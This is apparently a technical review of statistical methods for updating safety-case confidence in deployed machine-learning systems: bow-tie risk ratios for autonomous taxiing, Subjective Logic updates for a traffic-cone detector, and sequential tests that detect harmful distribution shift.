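Emergency braking has such a large effect because the formula uses its failure probability, which is now 0.04. Since the overrun probability rose tenfold, the earlier failure probability must have been about 0.004, a reliability of 0.996. Losing less than four percentage points of reliability therefore made failures ten times as common. Perception failover lost about the same amount, but it already failed a quarter of the time, so its failures became only 14% more common.

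Denney and Pai give the new risk ratio as about 10, comparing 24 per 100,000 with 2.39, the value after the first relaxation. Their own definition uses the approved baseline of 1.60 as the denominator, which makes the ratio 15. The choice of denominator matters when operators relax barriers one after another. Four successive increases of 50% would each give a ratio of only 1.5 if measured against the previous level, but together they multiply the risk by about five.

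Even at the higher risk, an overrun would occur only about once in 4,200 operations in these conditions. An airport could run the relaxed system for a long time without one, but barrier failures appear much sooner. The 2023 talk also gives rules for responding to changes in the accident probability. If it has risen but is still below the target, engineers improve the barrier or accept the risk. If it exceeds the target, they stop operating and reassess or redesign the system. Engineers following this rule would ground the aircraft after the second relaxation, before any accident had happened.

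### A limit of two failures in ten

The overrun target can itself become an indicator. From a target of one overrun per million taxi operations, Denney and Pai derive the limit "at most one in a million operations". If 10% of operations take place in the conditions of the bow tie, they shorten the exposure for those conditions to 100,000 operations, which allows one overrun per 100,000. But a million operations include 100,000 in those conditions, so one overrun among them would leave no allowance for the other 900,000. The baseline of 1.60 per 100,000 is above even this looser limit, so the illustrative numbers are not all consistent with each other.

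For perception failover, Denney and Pai want an indicator that responds within a few operations. They add one standard deviation (0.075) to the prior mean (0.75). A reliability of at least 0.825 would confirm that the barrier performs as designed or better. This means about eight successes in ten operations, so the indicator allows at most two failures.

They do not examine how often this indicator would raise a false alarm. The following percentages, which are not theirs, come from the binomial distribution and treat every operation as a demand, meaning an occasion on which the barrier has to act:

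| True reliability | Windows of ten with more than two failures |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 7% |
| 0.825 | 25% |
| 0.75 | 47% |
| 0.60 | 83% |

A barrier that performs exactly as designed violates its indicator in almost half of all windows, because it fails 2.5 times in ten on average and the limit is 2. Under UL 4600's rule, the true claim that the barrier is 75% reliable would therefore be declared false about half the time. A violation is less than twice as likely at a reliability of 0.60 as at 0.75, so a single violation is weak evidence of which value is right.

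Raising the limit to four failures in ten operations would reduce false alarms at 0.75 to 8%, but the indicator would also miss 63% of the windows at 0.60. A longer window helps much more. With a limit of 32 failures in 100 operations, violations occur in under 5% of windows at 0.75 and about 94% at 0.60. However, engineers would have to wait for 100 operations at dusk on a wet runway, and checking successive windows would add further false alarms.

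### How many times did the barrier have to act?

In most operations the markings are visible, so perception failover is not needed. If they are obscured in 5% of operations, the rate used in the prior, a window of ten operations will require it 0.5 times on average. Even if it failed every time, it would fail more than twice in only about 1% of windows.

The same problem affects the update. Denney and Pai count successes by subtracting failures from operations, so ten operations with four failures yield six successes. This treats every operation as a demand on the barrier. For the threat, however, they assume that the markings were obscured only four times. In that case, the barrier was needed four times and failed each time, so it had no successes. It could have succeeded six times only if the markings were obscured in all ten operations.

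The table shows the result of using the same number in both updates. The last two rows are a recalculation and do not come from the paper.

| Demands assumed in ten operations | Barrier reliability | Probability of obscured markings | Probability of obscured markings and barrier failure | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before operation | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.0125 | |
| Denney and Pai: ten for the barrier, four for the threat | 0.714 | 0.067 | 0.0190 | × 1.52 |
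| Four for both | 0.667 | 0.067 | 0.0222 | × 1.78 |
| Ten for both | 0.714 | 0.095 | 0.0272 | × 2.18 |

The 1.52 in the second row is close to the published risk ratio of 1.49, which is slightly lower because controller malfunctions also contribute to overruns. Any shared count between four and ten gives an increase between 1.78 and 2.18. The mixed count therefore understates the added risk whichever number is right, because it includes six barrier successes but not the six threats they imply.

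Four demands in ten operations would also be surprising in themselves, because at a demand probability of 5% this happens in about one ten-operation window in a thousand. An engineer who saw it should suspect that the markings had deteriorated, the weather had changed, or something else was triggering the barrier. Combining the ten operations with 200 earlier observations gives a demand rate of 6.7%, which hides how unusual the four demands are.

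To solve this problem, the aircraft has to log every occasion when perception failover should have acted and whether it did, because no choice of prior can replace that data. Keeping this log is harder than counting operations, since someone has to identify obscured markings without relying on the neural network that failed to detect them.

### Practical drift

Denney and Pai developed the method mainly because of practical drift, the gradual loosening of safety margins. In their example, operators let an aircraft deviate a little farther on a large, dry runway in clear weather so they can handle more traffic. This may be a sensible trade, and the operators are not trying to evade the safety case. But the aircraft then enters states that the safety case had ruled out, and once people stop seeing these states as violations, any further relaxation starts from the already loosened margins.

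The same thing happens in organizations without machine learning. Baron, an aviation safety consultant writing for the Flight Safety Foundation, describes an airline that had shift handover procedures but did not use them. After an accident, it immediately tried to return to them. Baron expects organizations to drift again over time, even after an accident.

Denney and Pai propose detecting drift by calculating the risk ratio repeatedly and fitting a straight line to the values. An upward slope means risk is increasing, and its steepness is the rate of increase. They give no threshold for the slope and no test of whether chance could explain it.

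The slope can also mislead, because the update keeps averaging new data with old. Suppose that operators relax perception failover once, its reliability falls to 0.60 and stays there, and every window of ten demands brings four failures. The estimated failure probability, divided by its original value of 0.25, develops like this:

| Windows since the change | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
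| Estimated ratio | 1.14 | 1.23 | 1.29 | 1.33 | 1.60 |

The line rises and then flattens, although the barrier has not changed since the first window. An engineer could mistake the early rise for continuing drift and the later flattening for an improvement. Estimating each window separately would avoid this, but with ten demands the estimates would vary too much to show a trend.

Drift in the surroundings changes the probability of a threat. If rain obscures the markings more often than before, the probability of that threat goes up while the barrier's reliability stays the same. Engineers could use the two separate estimates to decide whether to look at the operators' decisions or at the runway, provided that the demand count is right.

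### Uncertainty and the limits of the model

AdvoCATE passes only the mean of each distribution through the bow tie. If the beliefs about threats and barriers are independent, multiplying the means gives the correct mean accident probability but discards the uncertainty. For obscured markings combined with a barrier failure, the mean rises from 0.0125 to 0.0190. The standard deviation, calculated from the full distributions in the paper, is about 0.0055 before the update and 0.0068 after. The increase is thus about as large as the standard deviation of either estimate, which a risk ratio of 1.49 does not show. Denney and Pai plan to carry the full distributions through to the accident probability. The safety case could then include a level of confidence that the risk is below the target, instead of only a single estimate of the risk.

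They add that engineers may need another distribution and numerical methods if the binomial model stops fitting. The model could stop fitting if several aircraft taxi past the same worn markings on one evening. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* points out that a shift in the input data can invalidate the calibration behind a runtime threshold without necessarily making the system unsafe. The limit of two failures in ten depends on such a calibration, based on the 32 flight tests.

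The example covers only one set of operating conditions. To find out whether taxiing as a whole has become more dangerous, engineers would have to combine the bow ties for every kind of weather, light and runway, weighted by how often each occurs. Denney and Pai leave this to future work.

Some barriers, especially software and human procedures, may not have a defensible reliability figure. Denney and colleagues suggest that engineers either leave such barriers out of the calculation and justify them with a separate argument, or start from a prior on which the barrier is as likely to be ineffective as effective and work out how much risk reduction the other barriers must provide.

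No test campaign can directly confirm an accident target such as one in a million. Denney and Pai regard the risk ratio as a way to avoid this problem, and have not yet explored conservative Bayesian inference, a method designed for systems with few or no failures. A ratio is less sensitive to some errors. If the true failure probability of emergency braking were ten times the assumed value both before and after a change to perception failover, the ratio would still be 1.49. But the actual risk would be ten times higher in both cases, and could have been unacceptable from the start.

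## A traffic-cone detector: updating claims with Subjective Logic

Under UL 4600, a single violation makes a claim false, no matter how much evidence supported it before. A few failures barely change an estimate based on thousands of tests if it is updated with the Beta-binomial method. Herd, Heinemann, Jessica Kelly and João-Vitor Zacchi, all of the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich, wanted a rule between these two. Their rule raises confidence slowly while an SPI stays within its threshold and cuts it sharply after a violation. They tried it on a neural network that detects traffic cones at simulated highway construction sites.

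### Opinions

The method uses Subjective Logic, a probabilistic logic that Audun Jøsang developed, to express confidence. Jøsang (2013) argues in *Subjective Logic* that uncertainty about a probability needs its own number, because the same probability can reflect different amounts of knowledge. Someone might assign a probability of 0.5 to heads because they know the coin is fair, or to life on a distant planet because they know almost nothing about it.

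An "opinion" about a claim therefore has four parts, each between 0 and 1:

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Belief, b | Support for the claim being true |
| Disbelief, d | Support for the claim being false |
| Uncertainty, u | The remainder, which the evidence leaves open |
| Base rate, a | The probability of the claim before any evidence, usually 0.5 |

Belief, disbelief and uncertainty add up to 1. Laxman and colleagues used the same three quantities for their construction-zone function, but took them from expert judgment. Here they can come from counts. With r favorable and s unfavorable observations, let T be their total plus a constant W, called the prior weight. Each of the three quantities is then a share of T:

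b = r/T, d = s/T, u = W/T

The prior weight W is normally 2. A larger W makes uncertainty shrink more slowly as observations accumulate. With a = 0.5 and W = 2, each opinion is equivalent to a pair of counts, r and s, and corresponds to exactly one Beta distribution, with α = r + 1, β = s + 1 and mean b + a × u.

In tests before deployment, the cone detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a recall (share of cones found) of 95.66%. Herd and Heinemann use these results to assign the claim about the detector's performance an opinion with a belief of 0.9558, a disbelief of 0.0434 and an uncertainty of 0.0008.

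This belief nearly equals the recall and does not depend on what the claim requires. The test results would make a claim of at least 93% recall practically certain and a claim of at least 97% very unlikely. The belief would be 0.9558 in both cases, because the formula estimates how often the detector finds a cone, not the probability that it meets its requirement.

### Ten frames, one opinion

The detector is part of a driving function called Construction Zone Assist. Construction sites are hard to predict because they have irregular lanes, temporary signs, machinery and workers. The detector is YOLOv8, a common object-detection network, which Herd and Heinemann ran in CARLA, a driving simulator that supplies the true position of every cone.

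For each camera frame, the SPI monitor counts the cones within a set distance and calculates the share that the detector missed. A frame violates the SPI if this share is at least one half. After ten frames, the monitor converts the numbers of acceptable frames (r) and violating frames (s) into an opinion on whether the SPI holds, then starts a new window. Ten acceptable frames give a belief of 10/12, or 0.83, and an uncertainty of 0.17.

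The method later adds counts of cones from before deployment to counts of frames from operation. The two counts also measure different things. A detector that missed 40% of the cones in every frame would have a recall of 60% but would never violate the SPI, so each window would raise belief in a claim that rests on a recall of 95.66%.

The threshold can also be too strict when few cones are in view. If misses are independent, a detector that performs exactly as it did in testing violates the SPI in these shares of frames:

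| Cones in the frame | Misses needed for a violation | Violating frames |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4.3% |
| 2 | 1 | 8.5% |
| 3 | 2 | 0.5% |
| 4 | 2 | 1.1% |

These percentages are not from the paper. Herd and Heinemann's pseudocode counts a violation when the share reaches one half, but their description requires the share to exceed one half. Under the description, a frame with two cones would violate the SPI only if the detector missed both, which would happen in 0.2% of such frames.

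### Fusion and the refuting challenger

The update combines two operators. The first, cumulative fusion, merges the opinion on the claim with the opinion from the latest window. Van der Heijden, Kopp and Kargl (2018), in *Multi-Source Fusion Operations in Subjective Logic*, describe it as adding together the evidence from all sources. They also show how to convert an opinion back to counts, using r = W × b/u and s = W × d/u. Cumulative fusion on its own is therefore the Beta-binomial update in different notation.

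The second operator, the "refuting challenger", calculates how a defeater, a reason to doubt a claim, affects belief in that claim. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Integrating Defeaters into Subjective Logic-Based Quantitative Assurance Arguments*. Herd and Heinemann treat possible failure of the SPI as a defeater. They negate the window's opinion, swapping its belief and disbelief, to get an opinion on whether the SPI has failed. The challenger then moves belief in the claim to disbelief, in proportion to the belief that the SPI has failed, and leaves uncertainty unchanged.

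All the calculations that follow assume that this transfer is strictly proportional. If d_SPI is the window's disbelief, and b, d and u are the values after fusion, the new opinion is:

b′ = b × (1 − d_SPI)

d′ = d + b × d_SPI

u′ = u

A window without violations has a disbelief of 0, so the challenger has no effect and only the fusion affects the claim. If all ten frames are violations, d_SPI is 10/12 and the claim loses five sixths of its belief.

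Diemert, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, uses a similar penalty in a Bayesian network in the dissertation *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2026). A defeater with probability p and weight w multiplies belief in the claim by 1 − w × p. At full weight (w = 1), the factor is 1 − p, the same as in the proportional transfer.

### Why the rule is deliberately not Bayesian

Herd and Heinemann want confidence to grow gradually while there are no violations, since their absence is only weak evidence. They want any violation to lower confidence immediately, since it may mean that the claim no longer holds and engineers have to act quickly. Plain counting raises confidence gradually but barely lowers it after a violation. After 2,440 test results, a window with three violating frames would lower belief only from 0.9558 to 0.9547, too little for anyone watching a dashboard to notice.

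The proportional rule does not always have the second property either. Suppose engineers start with no evidence about a claim, so uncertainty is 1 and belief is 0. A window with nine acceptable frames and one violation then raises belief to 0.69. The violation only makes the increase smaller. This matters little for the cone detector at first, because its belief is high.

A sudden drop is useful as an alarm. But the rule uses the same number for the alarm and the accumulated evidence, so an engineer who sees a low belief can't tell whether the detector has performed poorly for months or only for a second. *CUBICS*, which Herd and Kelly wrote with another colleague, goes back to plain Bayesian counting.

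### The simulated drives

In the drive that Herd and Heinemann describe in most detail, the detector missed several cones, probably because other cones partly hid them. Belief in the SPI fell, and belief in the claim fell with it, then recovered slowly. By the end of the drive, uncertainty about the claim and belief in it were both much lower than at the start.

They also compare three scenarios:

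| Scenario | What happened to the opinion on the claim |
|---|---|
| Drive with SPI violations | Uncertainty turned into disbelief, and belief fell |
| Drive without violations | Uncertainty fell gradually, and belief rose |
| Shorter drive at night | Some uncertainty remained, because the drive produced too little evidence |

The scenarios show that the rule responds in the intended direction, but they are weaker evidence that its numbers are useful. Herd and Heinemann do not test whether a lower belief after one drive predicts more missed cones on the next, or whether plain counting would have led engineers to worse decisions on the same drives.

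### Two windows from the design-time opinion

Comparing two possible first windows, one with no violations and one with three, shows the size of the penalty. The paper does not include these calculations.

| | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before operation | 0.9558 | 0.0434 | 0.0008 |
| After a clean window | 0.9560 | 0.0432 | 0.0008 |
| After a window with three violating frames: fusion only | 0.9547 | 0.0445 | 0.0008 |
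| The same window: fusion and challenger | 0.7160 | 0.2831 | 0.0008 |

The clean window adds ten successes to 2,334, which increases belief by about 0.0002. The other window has a disbelief of 3/12, so the challenger moves a quarter of the belief to disbelief. This loss is more than a thousand times the gain.

Converting the last row back to counts gives about 1,756 successes and 694 failures, whereas the actual record is 2,341 successes and 109 failures. The challenger has the same effect as relabeling 585 successes as failures, although the car observed only three violating frames. Because uncertainty stays low, the corresponding Beta distribution is narrow, with 95% of its area between about 0.70 and 0.73. Read as a statistical estimate, the opinion would almost rule out the recall that the developers measured.

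This also makes recovery slow. If each window starts from the opinion the previous one produced, belief takes about 1,330 consecutive clean windows to return to 0.9558.

Herd and Heinemann move the lost belief to disbelief because they regard a violation as specific evidence against the claim, not as a sign of ignorance. An operator that moved it to uncertainty would also lower belief to 0.72, but the resulting opinion would be worth only about six observations, and five clean windows would restore the lost belief. That operator would have the opposite fault, because a single bad window would erase almost all the evidence from testing.

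### Adding uncertainty before deployment

Herd and Heinemann add uncertainty to the opinion in the table before starting their drives, for example because engineers may know too little about the quality of the test data. The earlier evidence then counts for much less. Under van der Heijden and colleagues' conversion, an opinion with uncertainty u is equivalent to 2(1 − u)/u observations, so an uncertainty of 0.1 reduces 2,440 cones to the equivalent of 18.

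The next table compares three starting points with the same ratio of belief to disbelief as the test results. The second and third levels of uncertainty are examples.

| Uncertainty at the start | Equivalent observations | Belief at the start | After a clean window | After three violating frames | Clean windows needed to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0008 | 2,440 | 0.956 | 0.956 | 0.716 | 1,330 |
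| 0.01 | 198 | 0.947 | 0.950 | 0.701 | 98 |
| 0.1 | 18 | 0.861 | 0.907 | 0.605 | 6 |

The penalty is about a quarter of the belief in each case, but the reward for clean windows is about 250 times as large in the last row as in the first. Belief can recover slowly but visibly within one simulated drive, as in the experiment, only if the added uncertainty has given the test evidence fairly little weight.

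This number therefore determines whether the claim recovers from a bad window after six clean windows or after more than a thousand. Doubts about a dataset's quality are little help in choosing it, because they concern how representative the test images are, not how quickly a claim should recover.

### Belief under a small, constant violation rate

A more serious problem is that, over a long period, even a very low violation rate drives belief toward zero. As evidence accumulates, each clean window restores less belief, while each violation still removes the same fraction of it. Herd and Heinemann do not discuss this consequence of the proportional transfer.

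Let R be the number of successes that corresponds to the current opinion, and T the total number of observations plus 2. Belief is R/T. A window with s violating frames changes these values to

R′ = (R + 10 − s) × (1 − s/12)

T′ = T + 10

Now suppose that one frame in 100 is a violation, so that nine clean windows are followed by a window with one violating frame. Over the ten windows, R gains 99 successes and then loses a twelfth of its total:

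R′ = (R + 99) × 11/12

If R is 1,089, the gain and the loss are equal, because adding 99 gives 1,188, and a twelfth of that is 99. R approaches 1,089 from any starting point and then stays there, while T grows by 100 every time. Belief is then about 1,089/T, which falls toward zero. Adding uncertainty before deployment changes how the decline begins, but belief still falls toward zero.

| Frames in operation | Belief, 1% violations | Belief, 0.1% violations | Plain counting, 1% violations |
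|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.956 | 0.956 | 0.956 |
| 1,000 | 0.468 | 0.888 | 0.966 |
| 10,000 | 0.088 | 0.592 | 0.983 |
| 100,000 | 0.011 | 0.107 | 0.989 |

After 100,000 frames, 99% of which were acceptable, the opinion is an almost certain rejection of the claim. This would be right if the claim were that no frame violates the SPI. But it makes no sense for a claim about recall, especially since a detector that performs exactly as tested would violate the SPI in several percent of frames with one or two cones.

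The window length also changes the result. Three violating frames remove 25% of the belief if they fall in one window of ten frames, but only 3% if they fall in one window of 100. With single-frame windows, each violating frame removes a third of the remaining belief, or 70% in total. Plain counting gives the same opinion however engineers divide the frames into windows.

Continuously discounting old evidence is one way to stop the decline. If the total evidence never exceeds the equivalent of 100 frames, belief under a 1% violation rate moves between about 0.85 and 0.93 instead of falling to zero. But the 2,440 cones from testing soon count for almost nothing.

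Another option is to store the counts separately and apply the challenger only to the opinion that engineers see. After 100,000 frames at the same violation rate, they would see a belief of 0.99 after a clean window and 0.91 after a window with one violation. This is closer to how Diemert treats defeaters in the Bayesian network. There, once engineers resolve a defeater, the claim regains exactly the belief that the defeater took away. Under Herd and Heinemann's rule, the penalty remains in the opinion even if engineers find and repair the cause of the violation.

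### Empty road as evidence

If a frame contains no cones, Herd and Heinemann's pseudocode sets the share of missed cones to 0, and the frame counts as a success. Confidence in the cone detector can therefore rise while the car drives where there are no cones.

With the uncertainty of 0.1 from the example above, 100 frames of empty road raise belief from 0.86 to 0.98. Empty road can also offset a bad window. The design-time opinion needs 1,330 clean windows to recover, which take 22 minutes of driving at ten frames per second, and the detector would not have to find any cones in that time.

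Empty frames also reduce the penalty for violations. Suppose three of the ten frames in a window contain cones and all three are violations. The monitor counts the seven empty frames as successes, and belief falls to 0.72. If it ignored the empty frames, the window's disbelief would be 3/5, and belief would fall to 0.38.

The taxiing example had the same problem with exposure, since the calculation counted a success for the barrier even when the barrier was not needed. The solution is simpler here because the monitor already has the cone count for each frame and can skip frames with none. A window without cones would then have an uncertainty of 1, and fusing it with the claim would change nothing. Subjective Logic suits this well because it can represent a lack of evidence without counting it for or against the claim.

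### Ground truth and independent windows

On a public road, the monitor would need a proxy for the true positions of the cones, and the proxy would sometimes be wrong. If these errors caused the monitor to wrongly flag 1% of frames, belief would decline as in the table above even for a perfect detector. Herd and Heinemann acknowledge that the method depends heavily on accurate data and well-chosen thresholds, which may take extensive tuning. They also suggest using it in simulation, in pilot projects and in "shadow mode", where software runs in a vehicle without controlling it. In these settings engineers can label the recordings afterwards, although the update then comes too late for an immediate warning.

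The method also assumes that windows do not overlap and are independent, but consecutive windows often show the same cones from nearly the same angle. If one parked truck hid the cones for 20 frames, two windows would consist entirely of violations, and belief would fall from 0.96 to 0.03.

*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) calls two opinions in Subjective Logic independent if their sources of evidence do not overlap. It distinguishes this from statistical independence, which concerns random variables. Two windows can consist of different frames and still be statistically dependent, as with the truck. For dependent evidence, Herd and colleagues recommend averaging fusion, which averages the counts instead of adding them, so repeated views of the same scene do not make an opinion more certain.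 They acknowledge that evidence in practice often violates the independence assumption, for example when several metrics use the same dataset or model.

### From the cone claim to the top claim

With Subjective Logic, unlike the true-or-false rule, a weakened sub-claim does not necessarily invalidate the whole argument. Herd and colleagues' 2026 paper assigns an operator to each kind of step in a safety case. If a claim needs all its sub-claims, the operator multiplies their opinions, which is a form of logical "and". If any one sub-claim is enough, the operator is a form of logical "or", and a weak sub-claim reduces confidence in the claim less. Fusion combines separate pieces of evidence for the same claim.

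Each step is also assigned an opinion about how well the lower claim supports the higher one. In the paper's example, this opinion has a belief of 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.05. The uncertainty accumulates over the steps, so belief in the top claim is only 0.86 even when belief in all the evidence is complete.

For the cone detector, one such step would turn a belief of 0.956 into a belief of 0.91 in the claim above. After the window with three violating frames, belief in the higher claim would be 0.68. Most of the penalty therefore carries over to the higher claim, unless another sub-claim can support it by itself. Engineers could include such a sub-claim for a car whose radar also detects cones, but they would first have to show that the radar does not fail in the same situations as the camera.

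### Safeguards against overreaction

Herd and Heinemann expect fleet operators to act on the updated opinions, for instance by adding human oversight or excluding certain scenarios when disbelief exceeds a limit. Engineers could use a drop in confidence to decide when to collect more data or retrain the detector. To avoid switching back and forth, Herd and Heinemann propose a minimum evidence window, so the operator responds only if the drop lasts for a set time or number of observations.

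This works if belief recovers quickly after an isolated violation. With a disbelief limit of 0.2 and a starting uncertainty of 0.1, a window with three violating frames would keep disbelief above the limit until two clean windows had passed, so a slightly longer waiting period would filter out the violation. If the calculation started from the original test counts instead, disbelief would stay above the limit for more than 100 clean windows. That is longer than almost any reasonable waiting period, so the operator would respond to a single bad window as if the problem had continued.

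They also propose discounting, but for indicators that engineers update rarely. Uncertainty would increase with time if no fresh evidence arrived, so an old assessment would gradually lose its influence. A car that produces a new window every second or so receives fresh evidence constantly, so engineers would have to discount during normal operation as well to prevent the long-run decline.

Third, Herd and Heinemann propose giving leading and lagging indicators separate sub-claims under a common parent. A violation of a leading indicator would immediately penalize its sub-claim, while lagging indicators, such as incident rates, would update their own sub-claim through fusion at scheduled reviews. This prevents double counting and keeps at least one statistical record free of penalties. But if the parent claim depends on both sub-claims, confidence in it still falls when confidence in the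 leading one does. They leave the exact combination rules, the discounting policy and a model of how successive windows depend on each other to future work.

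## Tracking a deployed model: windows, repeated checks and false alarms

The Beta-binomial update assumes that the failure rate stays constant, so engineers need another way to find out whether it has changed. Comparing recent failures with earlier ones at regular intervals can reveal a change, but each comparison adds another chance of a false alarm. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) presents a test that engineers can check after every observation while keeping the overall chance of a false alarm below a preset limit. The test is designed to raise an alarm only when a model has become worse by more than a stated tolerance.

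### Twenty chances for a false alarm

If a test has a 5% chance of a false alarm in each window and the windows are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 windows is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. After 100 windows it is over 99%. At ten frames per second, a monitor with ten-frame windows, like the one for the cone detector, completes 100 windows in less than two minutes. For the taxiing limit of two failures in ten operations, which a barrier that is working properly exceeds in 47% of windows, the chance of at least one false alarm reaches 96% after five windows.

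The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error among the checks. For 20 checks and a total of 5%, each check gets 0.25%. If monitoring has no planned end, the shares must keep shrinking to keep their sum within the total. Podkopaev and Ramdas try two ways of doing this. If each share is half the previous one, the twentieth check gets about 0.000005%, and almost no evidence would be strong enough to trigger an alarm. If the shares shrink with the square of the check's number, that check gets 0.008%. Even this version gave looser bounds in their simulations than the method they recommend. The correction allows for the worst case, although successive checks share most of their data and tend to give false alarms together.

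They also tested a textbook lower bound, without a correction, on data drawn with a known mean. The bound should be wrong 10% of the time. Its error rate stayed within 10% when they checked it once, at a sample size chosen in advance, but when they checked it repeatedly as data arrived, the share of runs in which it had been wrong at least once soon exceeded 10%.

### Window length and delay

Longer windows produce fewer false alarms but delay detection. The following table shows the size of this trade-off for a pedestrian detector whose miss rate doubles from 5% to 10%. The monitor raises an alarm if the detector misses more than 7.5% of the pedestrians in a window. The figures come from the binomial distribution and assume that observations are independent, windows do not overlap, and the miss rate doubles at the start of a window.

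| Pedestrians per window | Misses needed for an alarm | False alarms per 10,000 pedestrians, before the doubling | Chance of an alarm per window, after the doubling | Average number of pedestrians until the alarm, after the doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 401 | 65% | 15 |
| 100 | 8 | 13 | 79% | 126 |
| 500 | 38 | 0.15 | 97% | 514 |

Going from 100 pedestrians to 500 makes false alarms more than 80 times rarer but the delay four times as long. Whether the longer delay is acceptable depends on how quickly the vehicles encounter pedestrians. A large fleet may encounter 500 in minutes, while a single test car may need weeks.

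No window length suits every kind of change. If the detector stopped working altogether, the 500-pedestrian monitor would reach its alarm threshold of 38 misses after 38 pedestrians, but it would not check the count until the window ended.

### The alarm rule

Podkopaev and Ramdas compare a model's risk in operation with its risk on earlier test data, without using a fixed window. Risk is the average of a chosen loss. Engineers choose the loss, which must have known upper and lower limits. If the loss is 1 for a missed pedestrian and 0 for a detected one, the risk is the miss rate.

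Let R_S be the risk on the earlier data, R_T the risk in operation and ε the tolerance. The test decides between two hypotheses:

H₀: R_T ≤ R_S + ε

H₁: R_T > R_S + ε

Nobody knows either risk exactly, so the method uses a cautious estimate of each. From the earlier data, engineers calculate an upper bound U that is at least as large as R_S with probability 1 − δ_S. For example, 50 misses among 1,000 test pedestrians put the true miss rate below about 6.5% with 97.5% confidence. During operation, software calculates a lower bound L_t on R_T after each observation t. It raises an alarm as soon as

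L_t > U + ε

With a tolerance of 2 percentage points, the alarm in the example would come when the lower bound passed 8.5%.

The lower bound L_t must stay below the true risk in operation, R_T, at all times simultaneously with probability 1 − δ_T. If H₀ is true, an alarm can occur only if L_t has at some time risen above R_T or if U is below the true earlier risk. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most δ_S + δ_T, however often engineers check the result.

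The tolerance keeps harmless changes from raising an alarm. Camera images may start to contain more snow without the system missing more pedestrians, but a test for any change in the images would still raise an alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas ran a test of this kind on two slow drifts, one harmless and one that clearly increased the error rate, and it reacted similarly to both.

### How a confidence sequence works

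A 95% confidence sequence is a series of bounds, one for each sample size, that has a 95% chance of containing the true value at every sample size at once. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has that chance only at one sample size, chosen in advance.

One way to construct a confidence sequence is through imaginary bets. A bettor starts with one unit of money and bets that the miss rate is higher than some value m. After t observations the bettor's wealth is

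(1 + λ₁(z₁ − m)) × (1 + λ₂(z₂ − m)) × … × (1 + λ_t(z_t − m))

where z is 1 for a miss and 0 for a detection, and λ is the size of the bet, which the bettor must choose before seeing the outcome. If the miss rate is really m or lower, no betting strategy can expect a profit. A theorem called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ to at most δ. For δ = 5%, a bettor who turns one unit into 20 has strong evidence that the rate is above m. The lower bound L_t is the smallest m against which the bettor has not yet won that much.

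With m = 5% and λ = 1, each miss multiplies the wealth by 1.95 and each detection multiplies it by 0.95. At a true rate of 5% the bet is fair, because 0.05 × 1.95 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 1. At 10%, the wealth grows and passes 20 after about 160 pedestrians on average. The 100-pedestrian window in the table needs only 126, but it raises a false alarm about every 780 pedestrians, whereas the bettor has at most a 5% chance of ever raising one. The comparison favours the bettor, who knows the old rate exactly, uses a bet size suited to a doubling of that rate, and starts betting at the moment the rate changes.

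The guarantee covers only one test. A safety case with 50 SPIs, each with its own test at 5%, would have a 92% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests were independent. Lowering δ to 0.1% per test brings that chance down to about 5%, but the bettor then has to reach 1,000 instead of 20. That takes about 350 pedestrians instead of 160, so making each test 50 times stricter roughly doubles the delay.

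### What the experiments found

In the main simulation, a classifier sorts points into two overlapping groups. It is the best possible classifier when 25% of the points belong to group 1. It misclassifies about a third of group 1 but only 6% of group 0, so its error rate rises with the share of group 1. These settings give an error rate of 12.7% at the starting share of 25%, and 26% when the share reaches 75%.

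Podkopaev and Ramdas used 1,000 earlier data points to calculate the upper bound, which was about 2.5 percentage points above the measured error rate. They set a tolerance of 5 percentage points and then fed the test up to 2,000 new data points in batches of 50, with 250 runs for each of 20 shares. The test detected harmful changes sooner with bounds that account for the variability of the losses than with a simpler bound that ignores it.

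An increase counts as harmful once the error rate passes 17.7%, but the alarm is raised only when the lower bound on the error rate passes about 20.2%, because the uncertainty about the earlier rate is added to the tolerance. An error rate of 19% would therefore be unlikely to raise an alarm, however long the monitoring went on. Only more test data from before deployment can narrow this gap.

Two experiments used image classifiers:

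| | Handwritten digits | Small photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the images | Motion blur, a zigzag line or a shifted position | Three levels of fog |
| Monitored risk | Share of wrong answers | Share of images whose correct label is missing from a list of candidates |
| Tolerance | 10 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Changes that consistently raised an alarm | Shifted position | The densest fog |

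Shifting the digit hurt the network's performance the most, even though a shifted digit looks almost unchanged to a person. The result was the same for five retrained networks. An engineer who chose what to monitor by looking at the images would probably have worried about the zigzag line instead.

### A long good record delays the alarm

If the conditions keep changing, there is no single R_T to estimate, so Podkopaev and Ramdas use a different kind of bound and test the running risk, which is the average risk over all observations since monitoring began. This keeps the false-alarm guarantee valid under any drift, but it makes the test slow to detect a late change. Suppose the miss rate is 5% for a year, then doubles, and the tolerance is 2.5 points. The running risk does not pass 7.5% until after another year of similar traffic. An alarm before then would be a false alarm, because H₀ is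 still true.

The same thing happens on a smaller scale in one of their simulations, where the share of group 1 grows by 10 percentage points after every 200 data points. The test consistently detects the increase, but the current error rate passes the tolerance after 400 data points, while the running average passes it only after about 940.

*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) tests the current risk instead. Its H₀ is that the risk stays at or below a fixed limit at every step, and the alarm goes off when the bettor's wealth reaches 1/δ. This removes the averaging but not the whole delay, because the bettor loses money while the model performs well. In the example with λ = 1, 1,000 pedestrians at a 5% miss rate typically leave the bettor with less than a millionth of a unit. After the rate doubles, the alarm takes about 900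 pedestrians instead of 160. Timans and colleagues derive a worst-case delay that grows in proportion to the time before the change. They shorten the delay in practice by adjusting the bets to recent results, so the bettor stakes little or nothing while the model does well.

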